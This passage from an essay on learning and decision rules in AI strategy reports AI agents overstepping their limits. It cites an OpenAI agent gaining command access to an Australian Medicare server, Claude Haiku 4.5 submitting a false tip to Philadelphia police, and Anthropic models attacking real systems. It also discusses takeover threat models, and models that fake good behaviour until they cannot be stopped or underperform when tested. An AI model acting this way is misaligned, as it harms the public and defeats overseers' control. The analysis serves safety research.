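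A month later, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, falsely claiming to have seen someone matching the description. According to WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

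| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| The incident | June 19 | July 18 |
| The company knew of it | By August 12, 54 days later | September 28, 72 days later |
| The company told the agency | September 10, 83 days after the incident | October 7, 81 days after the incident |

Even then, the Australian government was slow to notice. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Philadelphia's police called Anthropic's delay "unacceptable", according to PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026).

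In both cases, most of the delay came before the company knew. The evidence existed from the first day, but nobody had looked for it. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review that covered billions of agent runs. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

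Brehmer would call these information delays, because only the report was late. A laboratory can shorten them by monitoring its agents as they work, but it can do little about the years a release may take to change how governments and rivals behave. Laboratories could therefore improve some of the poor feedback in AI strategy by changing how they operate.

The number of incidents can be a misleading measure of how much there is to learn from them. Anthropic's four cases, like the 42 bank failures in one crisis, are closer to one lesson than to several. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, after a misconfiguration had given the models internet access.

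Searches also miss incidents. A laboratory could estimate how many with the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two teams search the same logs independently. One finds 10 incidents and the other finds 8, with 4 on both lists. The second team caught 40 percent of the first team's incidents, so it probably caught about 40 percent of all incidents, which implies a total of about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain undiscovered. If both teams tend to overlook the same subtle incidents, the true number is higher.

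### How fast conditions are changing

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation.

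In October, by contrast, Google had found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, and that people remained involved even though AI had automated some parts, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). But in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. He meant AI systems helping people to build their successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

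Both of Google's statements could be true. AI may have become much more useful between October and late November, or it may do much of the work without yet raising the overall pace. The statements may also differ because a company has different reasons to stress or play down the same facts in a safety report than in an interview about product launches.

People can allow for a steady trend, as in the model of drift and delay, but if progress speeds up, the old allowance becomes too small. If the pace doubles, a lesson that takes 83 days to arrive is out of date by what used to be 166 days of progress. Multipliers across METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 would give 91 to 241 days.

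Even specialists had not expected this change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) is surprised that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He mentions that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. He adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became much clearer once METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders had seen only the released models, just as Hogarth's personnel manager sees only the people she hired.

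The uncertainty about pace has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, concluded from METR's figures that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration,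 based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

This simple rule sets a precise threshold, but measurements range from 1.1 to 2.9, falling on both sides of it. Whoever chooses the measurement method may therefore decide whether the rule applies. Because an expectation can trigger the rule, the company need not wait for late feedback, but the rule can be no more reliable than the company's forecasts of AI progress.

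### What a clean record shows

Laboratories have released many advanced models without causing a catastrophe, and it is tempting to treat this as a track record. Let *p* be the probability that a release causes a catastrophe, and assume that all releases are equally risky and independent. The chance that *n* releases pass safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that a clean record fails to exclude at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

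(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 releases, *p* is about 9.5 percent, so 30 releases without a catastrophe do not exclude a risk of nearly one in ten per release. A laboratory would need 299 such releases to exclude a risk of 1 percent, and about 3,000 to exclude a risk of 1 in 1,000, the break-even point in the invented release calculation.

A clean record also does little to settle disagreements between experts. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of each release at 1 in 100, an optimist puts it at 1 in 10,000, and a laboratory's managers consider them equally likely to be right. The chance of thirty clean releases is 74 percent if the pessimist is right and 99.7 percent if the optimist is. After thirty such releases, the managers should still give the pessimist a 43 percent chance of being right.

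Few people believe that past releases carried a risk near 9.5 percent, mainly because most of those models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, however badly they behaved. Their releases are therefore not evidence about the risk from more capable models. If only the last five of the 30 models could have caused a catastrophe, the sample is five clean releases, which do not exclude a risk of 45 percent. If only the last one could have, the figure is 95 percent.

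The risk may also be rising. If it doubles with each release and reached 10 percent for the latest, a laboratory would still have had about an 81 percent chance of a clean record so far, even though its next release would carry a 20 percent risk.

The same formula gives much more encouraging results for small faults. If a model has a million similar conversations without making a particular error, the laboratory can exclude an error rate above about 3 in a million, and it can collect that many conversations in a day. This is a large part of why the decisions at the top of the table are easier to learn.

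### The dispute over trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people cannot handle existential risks by trial and error. These are events that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential, so nobody could apply the lesson afterward. He also gave an early version of the argument about heuristics. People's intuitions about risk, he wrote, come from long experience with dangers like wild animals, epidemics and wars, which happened many times and left survivors, so those intuitions have had no chance to adjust to existential risks.

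In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute separate the time before an AI system is able to kill everyone from the time after. Researchers can run as many experiments as they like before that point, but their methods have to work on the first attempt after it. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but usually cannot reach to repair after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers can learn from weaker systems, but they doubt that the lessons will carry over to a system able to kill everyone.

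Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, asked in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) whether there has to be a first critical try. He ties the idea to the first point at which AI systems could take over if they tried, and describes several ways of reaching it. A single system might be able to take over alone, or a group of systems might be able to if they coordinated. Humans might also lose control because many systems sought power separately, over a short or long period. Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly prevent any single system from ever being able to take over, and that this is worth working towards. He thinks the other situations are harder to avoid if superhuman AI is used throughout the economy.

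On Carlsmith's analysis, whether the decision in the last row of the table ever arises is partly a matter of choice. A government can't make the first use of an all-powerful system repeatable, but it may be able to insist that no system has that much power. Such a limit is a simple rule, justified by the harm a mistake could do rather than by a record of past success. Somebody still has to judge when a system is close to the limit, before any system has crossed it.

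OpenAI has long argued for gaining experience as early as possible. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that the company needed to deploy less powerful versions of the technology, and to keep learning and adapting, so that there would be fewer situations with only one chance to get it right. He thought that this gradual approach, which the company calls iterative deployment, would also give the public and governments time to adjust. OpenAI hopes to replace one decision from the bottom row of the table with a long series of decisions from the third row.

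The Medicare breach gives OpenAI's approach some support. People had worried for years that an agent might break rules in pursuit of a harmless goal. An agent did so while it was still weak enough to do little damage, which gave OpenAI's engineers a real example to study. Anthropic likewise reported that when its models broke into real systems, they never tried to hide the evidence or coordinate with other agents, and in some cases tried to stop the task.

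Yudkowsky and Soares would be less reassured, because none of these models could have taken over the world, so none had to choose whether to. A much more capable system might see that behaving well is its best policy until it can no longer be stopped, and up to that point its record would look the same as a safe system's. More experience with weak models cannot distinguish these two cases unless researchers can also examine the models' internals or find some other sign that does not depend on behaviour.

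Iterative deployment also has a practical difficulty, because it works only if developers learn from one release before making the next. Google launched its fourth Gemini 4 model within seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Australian government did not hear about the breach for almost twelve weeks. A laboratory that releases models at Google's pace but takes twelve weeks to learn what went wrong with one will have released several more by then.

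Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative, but think that its effects will depend more on the pace of human and organisational change than on capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail, for example, will survive a cyberattack and can prepare better for the next one. Resilience lets people survive more mistakes and learn from them, though it does not make feedback faster.

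Kapoor and his colleagues take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. Much of the disagreement comes from that assumption. If well-prepared institutions can continue to withstand AI systems, there may never be a first critical try, and trial and error is a reasonable way to proceed. But if some system becomes able to defeat every defence, including a hospital's paper records, trial and error is reasonable only up to a point that nobody knows how to locate in advance.

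### Learning from near misses

Organisations had to learn from rare events long before AI. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, describes how they do it. One way is to take more from each event, by recording it in detail and asking people with different interests to interpret it. Another is to study near misses, which the paper calls near-histories. Airlines have very few collisions but many near-collisions, so they can learn more from the near-collisions. A third is to imagine hypothetical histories, in which small changes to what happened lead to different outcomes, and to treat what actually happened as one draw from the many possible histories.

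March and his colleagues recognised that near misses are ambiguous. When two aircraft almost collide, one person concludes that the danger is real because they came so close, and another that the system is safe because the pilots avoided the crash. The three researchers also distinguished reliable learning, in which members of an organisation come to share a stable interpretation, even a wrong one, from valid learning, which helps them understand, predict and control their environment.

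The Medicare breach can be read as minor or as serious. OpenAI told the Australian agency that the agent had read parts of some program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. But an agent looking for spending figures had found a way to run commands on a government server without a password, and nobody noticed for weeks.

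Imagining other histories helps to show which lessons depend on the interpretation.

| What might have been different | Likely result | What could show how close it came |
|---|---|---|
| The server also held patient records | A serious breach of privacy | The agency's records of where it keeps its data |
| The agent left itself a way back in | Access that could have lasted for weeks | Running the agent again in a copy of the portal |
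| OpenAI never reviewed its old logs | The flaw stays open until someone else finds it | OpenAI's policy on reviewing logs |
| A more capable agent covered its tracks | Unknown, since nobody might have found out | Nothing in the records from June |

Faster log review and a direct way for laboratories to alert governments would each have reduced the harm in the first three histories. Both lessons hold whether the breach was a lucky escape or a minor fault. The last history matters most for loss of control, but the breach provides almost no evidence about it.

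The Australian response illustrates the distinction between reliable and valid learning. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. The prime minister complained about the slow disclosure, which is easy to agree on because the dates are on record. It is much harder to establish whether the agent's behaviour was peculiar to one training run or a sign of what stronger agents will do, and a new law might depend on the answer.

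Unlike airlines, AI developers can put a model back into almost the same situation and change a detail to test what would have happened. Anthropic did this with an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems while believing it was in a simulation. The researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. This result weakened the comforting explanation that the model had attacked only because it was misinformed.

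Such experiments show how a model would have acted, but not how a government or a rival laboratory would have responded. The model may also realise that it is being tested. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon treats this possibility, along with deliberate underperformance, as a separate subject for assessment. Replays are also limited to current models and to situations that current researchers have thought of.

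A simple calculation shows why it is not enough to collect more near misses. If every catastrophe starts out as an incident of this kind, then

catastrophes per year = incidents per year × chance that an incident escalates

Suppose a company finds 20 incidents in a year and none escalates into a catastrophe. By the formula for clean records, the chance that an incident escalates could still be as high as 14 percent, which would mean nearly three catastrophes a year. If the company searches harder and finds 200 incidents, again with no escalation, the upper limit on that chance falls to 1.5 percent, but 1.5 percent of 200 is still about three catastrophes a year. The extra incidents lower this yearly limit only if the company learns from them what would have to go wrong for one to escalate, and how likely that is.

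## Philosophical arguments: does trust in a rule carry over to AI strategy?

Step 3 of the argument is that the trust that heuristics have earned in familiar settings does not carry over to AI strategy. Where results come late or never, nobody can use a track record to settle whether it does, so a defender of simple rules needs some other reason to rely on them. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly with charity or private life in mind rather than AI laboratories.

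### Choosing a way to decide

Thorstad and Mogensen begin with the view that the value of most options depends mainly on their effects in the very distant future, because so many people may live then. On this view, even getting up early could matter, since an early riser gets more writing done and might conceivably produce a book that people study for as long as they have studied Plato's *Republic*. But nobody knows whether getting up early makes the far future better or worse, and modelling its effects properly would take years. People who hold this view therefore seem unable to choose, or seem to need absurd amounts of thought for trivial choices.

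Thorstad and Mogensen's solution uses Herbert Simon's distinction between *substantive* rationality, which concerns what to do, and *procedural* rationality, which concerns how to decide. They imagine Frank, who buys shares in the company that his evidence favours, but only because voices in his head told him to. Frank made the right purchase but decided on it irrationally. If a choice can be rational in one sense but not the other, people may know how they ought to decide even when they cannot know which option is best.

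They illustrate this with three cases. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence, compare many causes, and model in detail the long-term effects of any causes aimed at the far future. Someone with five hundred dollars should let a larger organisation choose if possible, and otherwise go through the same steps quickly with much less detailed models. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should gather no evidence and consider only the next few hours or days.

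Seven factors explain the differences, according to Thorstad and Mogensen.

| Factor | When it favours a simpler procedure |
|---|---|
| Cost of deciding | Thinking uses time and money that people need elsewhere |
| Predictability | More thought would barely improve the forecast |
| Stakes | A better decision would gain little |
| Number of variables | A model has so many inputs that it can fit accidents in the data |
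| Extra assumptions | The model needs guesses that no data support, such as how population will grow with faster space travel |
| Errors in the inputs | People have to estimate the inputs, and their estimates lean one way |
| Testability | Nobody can observe the outcomes needed to measure the model's errors |

A laboratory with a model like Astra resembles the donor with a billion dollars. It has a large staff, and a mistake could be very harmful, so the first and third factors favour detailed modelling. Thorstad and Mogensen's paper therefore supports simple rules in AI strategy less strongly than its title suggests.

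The other factors point the other way, and the last is a particular problem for their advice to the rich donor. Thorstad and Mogensen themselves point out that testing a model requires observations of the outcome. A billion dollars pays for more analysts but not for observations of the year 3000. They argue that well-funded decision-makers can "probably" do better with detailed models because the right procedure is relatively clear in each case. In *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, which questions several defences of heuristics, DiGiovanni calls such judgments extremely unreliable when the aim is to improve the very long run. That seems right, since nobody has learned from experience which ways of giving away a fortune work best over a thousand years.

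### Common-sense morality and unforeseen effects

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends rules differently in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of a decision, makes a best guess at each part, and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as an expected-value calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. They then limit the influence of the most uncertain perspectives, however dramatic their conclusions.

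Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make it more likely that people eventually settle in space. In his example, a cautious sequence thinker halves the estimate for the vaccines twice and cuts the estimate for space research four times, by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent. That leaves a quarter of the first estimate and 1/8,000 of the second, so space research still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times that of the vaccines. Anyone who counts all the people who might live in space will easily reach such a figure. A cluster thinker would treat the calculation as one weak point in favour of space research and probably choose the vaccines.

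Karnofsky expects most of the impact of charitable giving to come from effects that nobody has thought of. In his experience, following common-sense morality, such as not letting the ends justify the means, often has unexpected good results, and violating it often has unexpected bad ones. He offers this as an impression, without counting cases.

He also compares a person making a strange and momentous decision to a drunk person who has just thought of a clever argument for jumping from a height. The drunk person could try to correct the argument for their drunkenness, but they would still be drunk while doing so. It is safer to have a limit that no argument can override. This reason for following a rule needs only that people can recognise the conditions in which their reasoning goes wrong, so it applies even if the rule has no record in AI strategy. Laboratory executives racing a competitor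 have good reason to suspect their own reasoning.

DiGiovanni's first objection is that a rule's success on a local scale may not extend to the far future. He later wrote that, to trust an intuitive comparison, people need a deep understanding of what determines the results on the relevant scale and evidence of consistent success in similar situations. He thinks they have neither when they try to weigh all the consequences of an action. Ngo replied that people in ordinary life also lack precise models and overlook possibilities, yet are not clueless. DiGiovanni answered that a comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in those gaps, which happens much less often in ordinary life.

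The objection is strongest for goals in the distant future. People have plenty of experience with whether a regulator will still cooperate five years after a laboratory lies to it, but none with whether the lie will improve the universe in a million years. Much of AI strategy falls between these cases, because many people mainly want to avoid a catastrophe in the next few decades. Suppose honesty raises the chance of cooperation between a laboratory and a regulator by 40 percentage points, and cooperation lowers the risk of a catastrophe by *x*. Honesty then lowers the risk by 0.4*x*. Long experience with people supports a figure like 0.4, but *x* depends on what regulators can do about a technology that nobody has built yet.

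Karnofsky concedes that people who work hard on an explicit chain of reasoning can eventually understand a subject well enough to predict what will happen in radically unfamiliar situations, where patterns from familiar ones are no help. He had resisted some arguments about global catastrophic risks because they looked like naive chains of logic, but he took them more seriously once he saw how much research lay behind them. He advises using sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

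### Does the error formula help when the model is wrong?

DiGiovanni's other objection concerns the statistics. Thorstad and Mogensen argue that a forecaster predicting how many miles a car will last should leave out the driver's weight, because including it increases variance more than it reduces bias. DiGiovanni replies that bias and variance are "irrelevant" when the model is badly specified, meaning that it omits something important or gets the structure of the problem wrong.

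The word is too strong. The error formula holds however wrong a model is, and an omitted consideration changes the bias without removing the advantage of low variance. Take the earlier comparison of a simple rule, whose predictions were 2 units too low on average, with a complex rule that was right on average but varied more. If something nobody thought of raises the true value by *u*, the simple rule's expected squared error minus the complex rule's is

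4*u* − 4

If *u* is zero on average, the simple rule keeps its lead of 4 no matter how widely *u* varies. Not knowing a model's flaws therefore does not cancel the statistical case for simplicity.

But if *u* is typically around 100, both errors are about 10,000, so an advantage of 4 is negligible. The result also requires *u* to average less than 1, and DiGiovanni argues that people aren't entitled to assume this. He argues that discovering a new consideration should change people's expectations about the ones still undiscovered, so they have no reason to treat the unknown effects as exactly balanced. If the average of *u* could lie anywhere between −10 and 10, the simple rule might be better by 44 or worse by 36.

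His objection therefore succeeds for effects over centuries, where the unknown part is far larger than everything else. It is less persuasive for a question such as how many attacks a model will enable this year, where disagreement among experts may be a bigger source of error than anything they have all missed. The formula applies only to estimates, so defenders of a rule such as "Do not lie to partners", which does not estimate anything, need a different argument.

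### Unfamiliar moral problems

In 2014, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene proposed the *No Cognitive Miracles Principle*, under which people facing unfamiliar moral problems should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning. Automatic responses draw on genes, culture and personal experience. If none of these provides information about a problem, Greene thinks it would be a miracle for the responses to be reliable.

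Greene (2017) argues in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* that people acquire good intuitions only from representative cases and from feedback that matches what they value. He illustrates how intuitions go wrong with rats that learn to press a lever for food. Under some conditions, a rat keeps pressing even after it has eaten so much that it no longer wants food, because training has attached a good feeling to the pressing itself. Similarly, a researcher who has spent a career seeing secrecy hold science back may still feel uneasy about keeping a result secret when the result would mainly help an attacker.

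Greene was replying to the philosopher Peter Railton, who takes a more favourable view of intuition. Railton imagines a defence lawyer who has presented overwhelming evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She drops her detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. In Railton's view, feelings like hers come from sophisticated learning from years of experience. Greene agrees, and both accept that intuitions mislead when they come from unrepresentative experience, but Greene thinks Railton puts the emphasis in the wrong place. The lawyer has faced many juries and heard their verdicts, whereas nobody has led a laboratory through several transitions to superhuman AI. Greene also points out that an equally perceptive prosecutor could use the same skill to convict an innocent man. An executive who is highly skilled at reading investors may likewise be no better than anyone else at judging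 what is safe.

Greene's principle offers only limited support for explicit calculation. He notes that every step in building and using a model can introduce an error. A rat with a mental map of a maze can find a new route when the cheese moves, but the map won't help if the cheese contains a slow poison the rat can't detect. The advantage of conscious reasoning is that people can correct it quickly when they learn something, but it may still be wrong at first.

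Dale (2020) argues in *Neurons and normativity* that Greene cannot say which problems are unfamiliar. Greene gave learning to drive as an example, but new drivers have been passengers since childhood and already know how to judge distances and read signs. Climate change may be new to most people, yet a daughter of climate scientists might have thought about it all her life. Dale sees no principled way to separate familiar problems from unfamiliar ones, and doubts that people could measure their own familiarity even if there were one.

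In his lecture notes *Cognitive Miracles*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill also points out that whether a problem is unfamiliar depends on how the automatic process works, and in ethics we know little about that. A situation can look new without being new to the process. For example, someone who has never seen a cartoon can easily follow the movements in one, even though our ancestors presumably had little experience of animation either, because the mind applies general principles about how objects move. Butterfill suggests asking instead whether a person's experience was representative and came with valid feedback, as Hogarth recommends. Greene proposed another sign of unfamiliarity, which is that well-informed people disagree about what to do, but Dale answers that people disagree about familiar problems too.

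Dale's criticism is weaker if trust in a rule depends on feedback instead of familiarity. The climate scientists' daughter has heard a great deal about climate change, but she has not seen how a series of her own decisions about it turned out. People can also compare the experience behind two rules without drawing a sharp line between familiar and unfamiliar. Butterfill's cartoon suggests comparing them by asking what each rule's success depends on. If it depends on how people react to one another, a new technology may affect the rule as little as a cartoon affects the eye.

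### Rules about people and rules about technology

Many AI researchers would endorse the rules "do not deceive partners for the greater good" and "publish research by default". Both are older than modern AI, and OpenAI's history includes a case of each.

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. In 2023 it left the model's size and training details out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety.

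The publishing rule comes from academic science, where publishing brought quick benefits because colleagues corrected a paper's mistakes and built on its results. Misuse was uncommon in most fields, because few papers enabled a lone reader to do much harm. That potential for harm depends on the technology. A 1995 paper on parsing sentences and a paper on building a model that finds flaws in banking software may follow the same academic conventions, but publishing them has very different effects. The people who learned the rule had mostly seen papers like the one on parsing.

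OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 is evidence that the company had begun to doubt the publishing rule, but not that the doubt was justified. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. That could be because the gradual release had given people time to prepare, or because the model had never been dangerous.

The rule against deceiving partners holds because people remember being deceived, resent it, and are less willing to cooperate afterwards, and working on AI has not changed that. In January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI's launch, co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the best strategy for recruitment in the meantime. Elon Musk, another founder, agreed. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its original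 mission, and the company published the email in its defence. People disagree about whether OpenAI misled anyone, but a lawyer from 1920 would have recognised a dispute in which former partners argue over an old promise with their letters as evidence. That lawyer's experience would not have helped with deciding whether to release GPT-2.

The honesty rule also protects people from errors in their own reasoning. Suppose that deceiving a partner would do more good than harm on 5 of every 100 occasions. A laboratory's leaders recognise all 5, but because deception would often suit them, they also see a justification on 19 of the other 95. They therefore believe deception is justified 24 times and are right about a fifth of the time. If they follow a strict rule instead, they miss 5 good opportunities and avoid 19 bad ones. They do better with the rule unless the average benefit of a good opportunity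 is nearly four times the average harm of a bad one.

These numbers are invented, but they show what someone must believe to make an exception for AI. The stakes might be so high that one justified deception outweighs many harmful ones. But high stakes also make false justifications easier to find, because almost anything seems permissible if it might prevent extinction. If the leaders saw a justification on 60 of the 95 occasions, the good opportunities would have to be worth 12 times as much.

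Long experience is weaker evidence for the honesty rule than it may seem. Most people learn only about the deceptions that were discovered, just as Hogarth's personnel manager saw only the applicants she hired. Successful liars know about deceptions that worked but have no reason to disclose them, so common experience probably exaggerates how often deception fails.

Support for the rule also depends on who the partner is. Greene thinks that moral intuitions deal fairly well with conflicts between an individual and their own group, where the familiar rules against lying and breaking promises apply, but much worse with conflicts between groups. A laboratory's dealings with its own safety team, and perhaps with a friendly regulator, are within a group. Relations between American and Chinese laboratories are between groups, so the rule has less support there.

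The honesty rule could become a rule about technology if AI agents start to negotiate for companies, because whether an agent remembers a deception, or responds to it as a person would, depends on its training.

Many rules in AI strategy depend on both people and technology. For example, the rule against releasing a model until tests rule out a dangerous capability depends on people because it restrains overconfident executives, and on technology because it relies on the tests. A laboratory could trust the rule to restrain executives because of experience in other industries, and still need new evidence that the tests work on each new kind of model.

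### Rules that a culture hands down

Greene counts cultural and genetic inheritance as forms of trial and error that differ from personal learning mainly in how long they take. A young executive who has never been caught in a lie can therefore learn the consequences of deception from the experience of people who have.

Evolution gives less reason to trust an organisation's rules than an individual's. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* points out that institutions learn their ways of deciding rather than evolving them biologically, so there is no direct evolutionary reason to trust them. A laboratory that adopts a rule of honesty is applying a rule taken from individuals. This seems reasonable when the laboratory's partners react to a broken promise much as they would react to a dishonest neighbour, and less so when staff change so often that nobody remembers the promise.

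An inherited rule is also old information, so it needs a stable environment even more than a personal habit does. Suppose that a deception gains 10, that the partner has an even chance of discovering it, and that discovery destroys *n* future dealings worth 3 each. The expected cost is

½ × 3 × *n*

With 20 dealings ahead, a deceiver stands to lose 30, which is more than the deception would gain. With 4 ahead, the loss is only 6, which is less than the gain. For most of history people expected to go on living among the same neighbours, which kept *n* large. A laboratory that believes the first superintelligence will settle everything within two years may think that *n* is very small. One of the conditions that made honesty worthwhile would then be gone, even though human nature had not changed. This is a reason to watch for such beliefs in a partner, and for laboratories to make agreements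 that outlast the race, so that everyone still has something to lose.

Cultures also tend to keep the rules that helped their own members, which may not help everyone. *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* applies similar reasoning to the far future. Nobody has ever died young or had fewer children because they misjudged how their actions would affect the distant future, so evolution has not made people good at such judgments. Culture has not made people good at them either, since no community has flourished because its rules would turn out well in a million years. This reasoning supports DiGiovanni's first objection, but it does not weaken the case for relying on inherited rules over the next ten years, because many communities have seen the results of keeping or breaking their word over periods of that length.

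### Calculation is untested too

A defender of simple rules can reply that explicit calculation has no track record in AI strategy either. GiveWell observes that when uncertainty is high, people have to guess a calculation's most important inputs, and that they often seem able to reach whatever conclusion they wish. Calculation then replaces an intuition about the choice with intuitions about its parts, which may be harder to judge. Thorstad and Mogensen imagine someone who must judge whether getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe while getting up late has a 10⁻¹⁴ chance. Nobody can tell these probabilities apart by intuition, although the second is a hundred times larger.

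This reply, the symmetry objection, correctly shows that a rule being untested in AI strategy is not enough reason to calculate instead. But it does not restore the support that simple rules lost. If people preferred a rule to calculation because the rule had worked before, and that record does not carry over to AI strategy, they lose that reason whether or not calculation has a record of its own. Step 4 of the argument claims only that the case for simple rules is weaker, so the objection does not refute it.

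The two methods also differ in how they handle news. Someone with a calculation can change one input and see what follows, whereas someone with a rule may have to decide whether the rule still applies. Karnofsky adds that calculation sets out a person's assumptions so that others can criticise them. A stated rule instead lets outsiders check whether people obeyed it. A regulator can find out whether a laboratory released a model that had failed a published test, but it will have much more trouble finding out whether the laboratory's estimate of a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster was honest. A regulator that doubts only the laboratory's reasoning would do well to ask for the calculation, but it should ask for a rule if it distrusts the laboratory's motives.

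Both methods may lack support. Thorstad and Mogensen discuss decision rules for people who cannot settle on one set of probabilities. A permissive rule allows any option that is best on at least one of the sets the person considers reasonable. For someone thinking about the far future, this rule allows both going to work and spending the day poisoning pigeons in the park. A strict rule allows only an option that is best on every set, and usually there isn't one. In the invented release calculation, the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, so the permissive rule allows both release and delay, and the strict rule allows neither.

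If no method is more accurate than the others, Thorstad and Mogensen would say people may as well use the one that takes the least effort. This is sensible for everyday decisions such as when to get out of bed, but saving a few analysts' work hardly matters to a company deciding whether to release its most powerful model.

DiGiovanni's solution is to rely on norms, such as honesty, that do not depend on adding up all the consequences. The rule against deceiving partners could therefore still be binding even if nobody can show that honesty improves the far future. This argument gives less support to the publishing rule, because researchers value openness largely for its results.

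Someone who follows a rule because they think deception is wrong no longer trusts it as a heuristic, so a record of good results is irrelevant. Such moral reasons also leave many choices open. OpenAI could have been completely honest with everyone about Astra and still not known whether to release it.

### Acceptable outcomes and reversible steps

Some researchers would change the aim of the decision. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes *robust satisficing*, in which a person first decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. On the surface, this method requires no probabilities.

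Take some invented values for a laboratory's options, where anything no worse than −5 is acceptable.

| | Model mostly helps defenders | Rival releases a similar model next month | Model mostly helps attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 10 | 4 | −50 |
| Release to trusted testers first | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| Wait | −3 | −6 | 0 |

Only the restricted release is acceptable in all three scenarios, so a robust satisficer chooses it. Someone who maximises expected value would release to everyone if the chance of the third scenario were below about 7 percent and the other two were equally likely. The restricted release is attractive because nobody has to decide whether the chance of the third scenario is 5 percent or 10.

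Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise two challenges to this norm. One is that its appeal may depend on probabilities after all. Suppose the laboratory raises its standard and accepts only outcomes of −3 or better. Each option now passes in two scenarios out of three. If someone splits the third scenario into attacks on hospitals and attacks on banks, with the same values for both, waiting passes in three out of four and the others in two. If someone instead splits the second scenario by naming two possible rivals, waiting comes last. The ranking changes even though the facts are the same. Counting scenarios treats them as equally important, which is very close to treating them as equally likely.

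Their other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for "good enough" when they could look for the best option and still give weight to robustness. With a line at −5 in the table, an outcome of −4 counts as no worse than one of +10. That can be reasonable when the line marks a real threshold, such as the point where a company goes bankrupt or a hospital has to turn patients away, but it is harder to defend when somebody chose the line to end a discussion.

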